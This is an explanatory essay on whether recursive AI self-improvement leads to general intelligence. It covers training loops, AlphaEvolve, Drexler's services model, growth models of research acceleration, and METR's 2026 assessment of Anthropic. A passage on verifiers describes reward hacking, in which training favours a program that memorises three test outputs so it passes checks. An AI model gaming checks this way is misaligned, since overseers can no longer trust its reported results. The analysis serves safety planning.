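# Recursive narrow techniques, general intelligence and AI safety strategy

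## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn widely different and unfamiliar tasks roughly as well as a human can. AI companies build today's leading systems by narrower means, adjusting a program until it predicts data well or scores well on tasks that a computer can check. These systems now help build their successors. People disagree about whether this approach will lead to AGI. The answer matters for safety planning because methods for controlling today's systems may not work on a different kind of system.

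The dispute became concrete in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Since October 2025 Anthropic's index of test scores had grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

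Readers drew very different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond people in virtually every domain) within a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Patel's forecast and doubts it. He thinks gains on automatically checkable tasks do not show that models are gaining the other abilities needed for sustained self-improvement. Much of the disagreement is about Patel's step from excellence at AI research to excellence in every field.

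### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A text, an image or a chess position goes in as numbers, and other numbers come out that stand for a prediction or a choice. The weights start out random and the output is worthless. Training requires a loss, a single number for how bad the output was on a given example. Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight slightly in that direction:

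new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this step on one example after another, updating billions of weights at once.

Pretraining applies the procedure to text. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which is a word or a piece of one). The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the passage begins "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Because the next word is already in the text, nobody has to label the examples, so developers can use enormous quantities of text.

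Reinforcement learning trains a system on its own attempts at a task instead of on a reference text. A reward scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. Salvaggio credits this variant with a good part of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. A verifier is a procedure that checks outputs reliably and with little effort. A well-specified task is one that can be graded by a verifier, or at least against a clear set of criteria.

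### Narrow techniques and narrow competence

Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both narrow techniques because each optimizes one fixed, measurable objective, regardless of the range of abilities that results. Narrow competence is a property of the finished system, meaning that it does well in only one limited domain. The everyday term "narrow AI" does not distinguish between the two, which caused little confusion with older systems because they were narrow in both senses.

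One example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. It played chess better than any person but could do nothing else. DeepMind used the same procedure for Go and the Japanese game shogi but trained a separate network for each game, so a technique that worked for several games produced systems that could each play only one.

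DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it to match shapes that laboratories had measured. Biologists in many specialities use its predictions, but its competence is still narrow.

Developers build a frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, by applying narrow techniques in sequence. Yet the resulting system writes software, translates, solves mathematical problems and discusses case law. "It was only trained to predict the next word" is therefore a poor argument that the model's competence is narrow. The model's breadth is an equally poor argument for general intelligence, because it may not extend to subjects that the training data do not cover.

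The hardest case is a hypothetical agent (a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions) that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. AI research is demanding, since it takes programming, statistics, a choice of hypotheses and a sense of when to give up on one, but it is a single domain, so the agent's competence is narrow. The engineers behind AlphaZero could not have beaten it at chess, and a narrow researcher might similarly build a system more general than itself, though nothing guarantees that it would. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Recursive AI" from AGI. It defines Recursive AI as a system that can carry out the whole of AI research and development without human input, and lists it among the kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

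### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero in long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

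A different tradition defines intelligence by learning. For the AI researcher François Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew and had practised beforehand. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the field's definitions by whether they require a machine to be able to do the tasks already or to be able to learn them.

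OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defence of this approach, that the effect on work is what society cares about. It also gives the main objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property, so the definition mixes a claim about ability with the economics of deployment. Mixing the two has large effects on forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The survey's median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires that employers find the machines worth using, was 2116.

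A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A collection of ten thousand specialised programs, one for each common job, might do most paid work and so meet OpenAI's standard. But it could not do a new occupation until engineers trained another program, so it would clearly fail Chollet's standard. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting definitions based on range and still lack whatever those definitions were meant to capture. Conversely, a system that started with no knowledge but could master any subject from a handful of examples would, on its first day, score close to zero on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues.

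Some researchers reject the notion of general intelligence altogether. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that people are not general either. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, who is weak beside an ordinary chess program. People call him good only because they compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, and it counts against any definition that requires competence at everything. It counts much less against a comparative definition, on which a machine is general to the extent that it can take up new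 and varied work as people do.

Generality in that sense comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an influential scheme by Morris and colleagues, which has only the classes "narrow" and "general", with a later one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that has five levels. For judging whether current methods are enough, the most useful definition of general intelligence is the ability to become competent at widely different and unfamiliar tasks. This definition leaves out whether machines replace human workers, which depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on what the machines can do.

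### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines could improve machines without limit goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

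1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 1 of Good's argument assumes a machine that already has general intelligence, because Good's machine is a superb designer by virtue of being superb at everything. The argument gives no reason to expect such a machine. To apply it to current AI, a proponent has to weaken step 1 to something like "a machine surpasses every person at AI research". Step 3 still holds, but the conclusion is now only that each machine is better than the last at whatever the research process measures. Extending this to ability in every other field requires a further premise, and Patel's forecast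 relies on one of this kind.

Step 4 also relies on an unstated assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good leaves the repetition of the process implicit, and that repeated improvement can explode, merely multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out. Suppose the first cycle adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later cycle adds r times the previous gain, where r is a constant that Good's premises don't determine. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their sum never passes 20. If r is 1, each cycle adds another 10 points without end, and if r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

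Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge (1993) quotes that forecast in *Technological Singularity* and says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date has passed, but this doesn't affect his argument, which is about what would follow from such a machine whenever it was built.

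### Two separate questions, three scenarios

Recursion in AI development takes two forms. In a data loop, a system's checked outputs become its own training data. In a research loop, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The question of how much recursion speeds up progress is independent of whether general intelligence requires a missing ingredient, something that scaled-up current methods do not supply.

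If the missing ingredient is lasting memory, AI agents could still double or triple the pace at which models improve at programming and mathematics without giving them that memory. If nothing is missing, recursion could still be weak, because experiments need scarce computer chips and take time to run. General intelligence would then arrive through years of ordinary scaling. METR's figure for Anthropic is evidence about speed on tasks that are easy to verify, and it provides little evidence about whether an ingredient is missing. It is also limited as evidence about speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

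Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Their "capability crux" is whether scaling is enough to reach AGI, and their "takeoff crux" is how fast capabilities rise once AI matches people on key cognitive tasks. The two questions are logically separate but may be linked in practice, because faster research might uncover the missing ingredient sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes new AI paradigms among the advances that automated research could bring. Sarma and colleagues report the opposing view that current systems cannot invent the architectures that would replace them.

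Anyone planning over a fixed period faces three scenarios. In the continuation scenario, current methods already have everything general intelligence requires, and developers push them far enough to reach it within the period. In the new-method scenario, current methods lack something, human or automated researchers find it within the period, and general intelligence arrives through a substantially different method. In the non-general scenario, neither happens, and AI grows very capable in many domains without becoming general before the period ends. Recursion can be weak or strong in each scenario.

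| Scenario | Weak recursion | Strong recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Years of scaling and refinement, with people still doing most of the research | The same kind of system becomes general within months, with little time to test each version |
| New-method | People find the method, at a date that trends in current models do not predict | Automated research finds the method, or quickly develops it once people have found it |
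| Non-general | Steady gains, one domain after another | Very fast gains on well-specified tasks, with little change on tasks that are hard to grade |

The boundaries between the scenarios are less sharp than they look in the table. If current methods would produce general intelligence in forty years, a laboratory with a ten-year plan still faces the non-general scenario, even though no new method is needed. The line between a refinement and a new method is also partly a matter of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as the model gains experience. Most engineers would call that a refinement, but a safety team might call it a new method if it had designed all its tests for models that stay the same after release.

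## How narrow techniques improve on their own output

Training a system on its own output improves the system only if the output gets better before it goes back into training, or if some check separates the good output from the bad. Without either, a model that trains on everything it writes learns to write the same things with the same mistakes.

### AlphaZero's data loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does both. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. It also produces a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end. The network began with no knowledge of the game except its rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop that made it strong:

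1. Before each move, a search program simulates many continuations from the current position. It prefers moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to promising positions, and moves that it has rarely tried.
2. The program counts how often the simulations began with each candidate move. The counts give a second set of probabilities, usually better than the network's first guess because they reflect what happens several moves later.
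3. The program picks a move according to the second set, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The result counts as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves the network's first guess towards the search probabilities and its estimate of the outcome towards the actual result. The updated network then guides the search in the next games.

The loss for one position combines the two targets:

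loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search and p(a) is the probability the network gave it before the search. The last term penalises large weights. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that the move wins a rook and gives it 0.7. Training raises the network's probability towards 0.7. The next search then starts with the knight move near the top of its list and can use its time to look further ahead.

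The search relies on the network's own estimates, so it can share their errors. The rules of the game, which are a perfect verifier, determine the result without using those estimates.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It achieved this despite examining only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which Silver and colleagues attribute to the network's ability to pick out the moves worth examining. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games and only 64 to train the networks on them.

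Board games suit this loop unusually well. A computer can simulate them perfectly with very little computation, and nobody disputes who won. AlphaZero also always had an opponent of its own strength. Even when both sides played terribly, the games had winners and losers, so it could learn from the start.

### Language models and verified answers

Developers use a simpler loop for language models. They have the model write many answers to each problem in a set, run a verifier on the answers, train the model on the results, and repeat with the improved model. Some keep only the accepted answers and train the model to reproduce them word by word, as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also use the rejected answers by making them less likely.

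Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any given problem on one try. The chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one correct answer is about 89%. If the model tries each of 1,000 problems ten times, about 2,000 of its 10,000 answers will be correct, and these will cover about 890 of the problems. If training on the correct answers raises the model's success rate to 35% per try, ten tries will cover almost 99% of the problems, and the developer will need harder ones.

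All of this depends on finding the 2,000 correct answers among the 10,000. Without a verifier, the developer can only train on all 10,000, which leaves the model's accuracy at 20%. Taking the model's most frequent answer to each problem is a partial substitute for a verifier, and it works when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones agree. But if the model makes the same mistake in six tries out of ten, the developer will train it on that mistake.

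Mathematics and programming suit the loop because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, synthetic data (training examples that a model wrote) has been fairly effective at filling gaps in these subjects.

The 89% figure also depends on the model having some chance at every problem. A model that always solves 200 of the problems and never solves the other 800 has the same 20% average, but it would still solve only 200 with ten tries at each. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. In one common version, the training program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and subtracts the average reward for that problem. If two answers in ten are correct, they score +0.8 each and the others score −0.2. If none are correct, every answer scores zero and the weights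 do not change. The loop therefore improves the model most on problems it can already solve occasionally.

### AlphaEvolve and the research loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, runs a similar loop on computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program a score. The system then repeats a cycle:

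1. It takes an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model from Google's Gemini family proposes a specific change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database stores the program and its score, and favours high-scoring but varied programs when it supplies material for later prompts.

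The model's weights stay the same throughout, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. That paper uses a similar system to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without creating a forbidden pattern, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The improvement builds up in the stored programs. Passing it on to the next model would require training that model on what the search found, which Novikov and colleagues call a natural next step.

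AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on both of the problems tested when the model started from the same program every time instead of drawing on the database. It did better with stronger language models. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve becomes part of a research loop when Google applies it to the machinery behind its own AI. Novikov and colleagues report four such uses:

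| Target | What the evaluator checked | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator based on past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Matrix-multiplication code for training Gemini | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average, which cuts Gemini's total training time by 1% |
| Attention code for running a language model | Running time, with correctness tests on random inputs | 32% faster |
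| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs) | Size and power use, with a check that the circuit still works | Removed unnecessary bits, which later design tools also caught independently |

The 1% cut in training time is a small but real case of a model making its successors cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each cycle of improvement takes months. If each cycle took three months and cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles, or about 17 years. The time saved for engineers may matter more, since work on the matrix-multiplication code took days instead of months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the much broader claim that AI is already accelerating AI development.

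A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for managing stored data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind chose which successes to publish and reported no failures or costs, so these examples show that the method has many uses but not how often it works. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers still have to provide a starting algorithm and the goals (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

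Other systems from 2026 automate more of the loop. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the search procedure and the model only proposes changes inside it. *AgentDiscover* (2026) presents a system in which an agent runs the search itself, though it still depends on a verifier to score the results. The paper also describes Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads every earlier version of the software around a model, along with scores and records of what happened, and decides what to change next. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) cites half a dozen more discovery systems from the same year, including EvoX, SkyDiscover and CORAL.

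### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

AlphaEvolve improves AI technology without being a general agent that rewrites itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had argued years earlier that recursive improvement would probably look like this. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems each perform a bounded task. Some of those tasks are the ones that make up AI research. His argument is short:

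1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, piece by piece.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore automate and speed up those parts too.

By 2019 researchers had already automated some parts of AI development. Programs tuned the settings of training runs, and reinforcement learning had found better network designs and better rules for updating weights. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. As researchers automate the remaining parts, progress per hour of human work keeps rising. No single system improves itself, but the whole stock of tools and methods improves, as already happens in the research community.

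A tool doesn't need much intelligence to contribute to AI research. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay, Drexler gives the example of automatic differentiation, software that works out how the loss changes with each weight. Researchers used to derive those formulas by hand for each family of models. Automating this tedious step opened the field to far more people and helped start the boom in deep learning. He thinks many such advances are now happening at once.

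Drexler also answers the objection that a collection of specialised programs needs engineers for every new occupation, by counting the engineers' work as one more service. When a customer asks for something new, development systems interpret the request, then build, test and deliver a program that does it. The collection as a whole could then learn unfamiliar work even if none of its members could. This would satisfy a definition of general intelligence based on learning, provided that the development service can handle unfamiliar tasks without human experts. Drexler also separates building a system from using it, since a translation program doesn't need to build other programs, and he bases several safety proposals on this separation.

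Step 1 is the weak point because it assumes that AI can eventually do every human task. People who believe in a missing ingredient deny this. If one essential research task needs that ingredient, people will have to keep doing that task while the rest of the research gets faster.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically for specialised systems. They assume that a single model must learn a problem with D dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways inputs can vary, while each specialist learns a simpler problem with only d. Leaving out constants, the error after N examples shrinks as N^(−1/D) for the single model and N^(−1/d) for a specialist. With a million examples and D = 10, the single model's error is about 0.25. Ten specialists with d = 2 and 100,000 examples each have a combined error of about 0.03. But the calculation assumes that every task reaches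 the right specialist and that the single model cannot learn the simpler structure. Large language models seem to learn much of it, so the real advantage is probably much smaller.

Developments since 2019 only partly fit Drexler's model. AlphaEvolve has the structure he described, with separate components and people choosing the goals. The component that proposes changes is a general-purpose language model, though Drexler allowed for components with broad knowledge. AgentDiscover gives one agent more of the process. Drexler expected optimisation to keep each component focused on its own task, but this becomes less true as developers give a single agent more of the work.

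### Where the loops break

Many tasks have no verifier. No program can reliably tell whether a history of the French Revolution is insightful or whether a research question is worth two years of someone's time. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes experiments that people must do by hand. AI research is only partly checkable by computer. A program can time a piece of code, but judging which idea to pursue next is much harder to automate.

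A verifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong training data when problems are hard. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model gets 200 answers in 1,000 right, the verifier accepts those 200 and 40 wrong ones, so 17% of the training data is wrong. If the model gets only 10 right, the verifier accepts those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of the training data is wrong. The loop is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where new training data would be most valuable.

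That calculation treats the verifier's errors as random, but training makes them more common because it reinforces whatever gets a high score. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and the verifier tests it on three particular lists. A program that stores the three correct outputs gets full marks, and training will make such programs more frequent. Novikov and colleagues guarded against errors like this. Their evaluator rounded the entries of each matrix-multiplication method to exact values, so that small numerical errors could not pass as a solution. They tested the new training code on cases that the search had not used. Tests on random inputs were not enough for the attention code, and human experts confirmed that it was correct for every possible input.

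A model can lose diversity even with a perfect verifier. Suppose it solves a type of problem by a common method in 90% of its correct answers and by a rare one in the other 10%. If the developer trains it on ten correct answers, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them uses the rare method. In that case, training makes the rare method rarer still, and after a few rounds it may disappear. The verifier cannot prevent this because both methods are correct. The loss shows only when a harder problem needs the rare method.

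Designers can slow this process. DeepMind added random noise to AlphaZero's first guesses so that it would keep trying unusual moves. AlphaEvolve's database is designed to keep different kinds of programs. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the measure they cared about. A related problem is that a model's output carries the biases of its original data, and Liao and colleagues note that synthetic data makes these biases worse.

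Slow feedback also limits these loops. AlphaZero could finish a game and learn from it almost at once. AlphaEvolve reached its improved matrix multiplication through 15 mutations, each of which a computer could test. If each mutation had needed a six-month field trial before the next could begin, the sequence would have taken seven and a half years, and faster computers would not have shortened the trials.

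### Widening what can be checked

Developers can turn an open-ended task into a well-specified one by building a verifier where no natural one exists. For a task like writing a legal memo, a language model can draft a list of criteria, such as whether the memo identifies the relevant statute and answers the best opposing argument. A second model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the share of criteria met becomes the reward. In AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues let language models grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as a program's simplicity, though they had not optimised the system for this. They also point to Google's AI co-scientist (2025), which uses ordinary language for both scientific hypotheses and the criteria for judging them.

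Grades from a model are weaker evidence than the result of a chess game. The criteria cover only what somebody thought to list, and the grader may miss the same mistakes as the model it grades. A memo could meet every criterion and still give bad advice. This problem matters more when a developer trains a model heavily to meet the criteria, for the same reason that the sorting program learned to store three answers.

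The evidence for simulated environments is stronger, at least where the simulator is accurate. AlphaEvolve developed its data-centre scheduling rule in a simulator that Google had built from records of its own machines. Measurements after the rule went into use confirmed the simulated gain. A computer can also compare delivery routes without anyone driving them. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that the delivery company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of driving a year.

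Building such environments takes time and money. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several of these companies, told Transformer that if developers go too fast, "you'll just produce slop." He said the main constraint is human expertise. One of his company's projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and designing its tasks requires people skilled at attacking AI systems, few of whom are available to hire.

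Whether this bottleneck lasts depends partly on how much data future systems will need. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects AI to become far more efficient at learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what self-driving cars have needed, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn from as little practice. Such a system might learn mostly in digital environments and need only a small sample of human work to confirm that its skills carry over. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, because it is unwritten knowledge in experts' heads or would have to come from studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects it would take months to gather enough data to begin,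 and that the first attempt would fail.

Davidson's point is a good argument against assuming that machines will always need as much data as they do now. But Reed's objection would apply even to a perfectly efficient learner, because it would still have to get unwritten facts from people or experiments, at whatever speed they allow.

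## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress

When AI takes over research work, a laboratory gets more research done and progress speeds up. But each improvement also uses up an idea that was fairly easy to find, and the next one usually takes more work. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is larger. Economists who study long-run growth have a simple model of this, which researchers now apply to AI.

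### The growth model

Let A be the level of a laboratory's software, meaning how much its algorithms achieve with a given amount of computing hardware. If A doubles, the laboratory can train an equally good model with half the computation. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software. In the standard model,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to added effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), because researchers get in one another's way and sometimes duplicate work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about a quarter each time the software doubles.

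While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times that of R. With λ = 0.6, a laboratory that expands its research staff by 10% a year would improve its software by 15% a year if β is 0.4, and by 7.5% a year if β is 0.8.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, so assume that effective research effort rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

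growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table uses λ = 0.6 and assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Time per doubling, compared with the one before | About 13% less | About 15% more |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
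| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| First five doublings together | 3.9 years | 6.7 years |

At β = 0.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight years, which would make A infinite. Real software would reach an efficiency limit long before that, so the model is a better guide to the next few doublings than to where the process ends.

A loop that slows down can still produce a great deal of progress before it does. Suppose β is 0.8 and automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. The growth rate jumps about fourfold, then declines as ideas get harder to find. By the time it returns to its old level, the software has improved a thousandfold. If the software had been doubling once a year, that improvement would take about five years, instead of ten at the old rate.

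### Scarce compute and unautomated steps

The model so far treats research as pure labour, but AI researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies progress by about 1.46.

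Combining labour and compute in these proportions changes the growth model's result. With compute fixed, only the labour part of research effort rises with A, so progress accelerates only if 0.55 × λ/β exceeds 1. In the favourable case from the table, fixing compute is enough to lower the ratio from 1.5 to about 0.83. Each doubling then takes 5% longer than the last instead of 13% less time.

Greenblatt's formula is fairly optimistic, because in it extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit. On a stricter view, a laboratory needs labour and compute in roughly fixed proportions. If its chips can run 100 large experiments a month and its staff already have 100 good ideas a month, more ideas would help only by letting the laboratory choose better experiments.

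Steps that AI can't do have a similar effect. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project takes 19% of its former time, so it goes about five times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. Moving staff to the remaining steps helps if several people can share the work, but not if one director has to decide which model to train next.

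*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts these effects into one framework. It represents AI progress as a graph in which arrows connect quantities such as capability and research. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

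Suppose that in a loop with three arrows, a 1% rise in capability adds 1.5% to research labour, a 1% rise in labour adds 0.5% to total research effort, and a 1% rise in effort adds 0.8% to capability. The product of the three effects is 0.6, so an initial 10% improvement in capability eventually grows to about 25%. This product plays the same role as the ratio r in the discussion of Good's argument, and one weak arrow can keep it below 1 even when the others are strong.

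### METR's study of Anthropic

Estimating the strength of a real loop requires a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. METR's study of Anthropic relied on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index gives every model a capability score C and every benchmark (a standard test for AI models) a difficulty D. A statistical procedure chooses all these values together to match the known test results as closely as possible, using the formula

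expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if no single test suits both, because other models have taken the easy tests and the hard ones.

Points on the index have no natural meaning outside it, so gaining points at 1.9 times the earlier rate does not necessarily mean that the models' usefulness is growing 1.9 times as fast.

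METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

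The figure of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) describes only the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the index. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

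Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which did not include the newest models. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview in April was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

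The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Anthropic ran into the same sensitivity when it tested Mythos Preview. Growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The later date leaves only a couple of months of data after the change, so one very good model has a large effect on the slope.

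According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, which is still an acceleration but a much smaller one.

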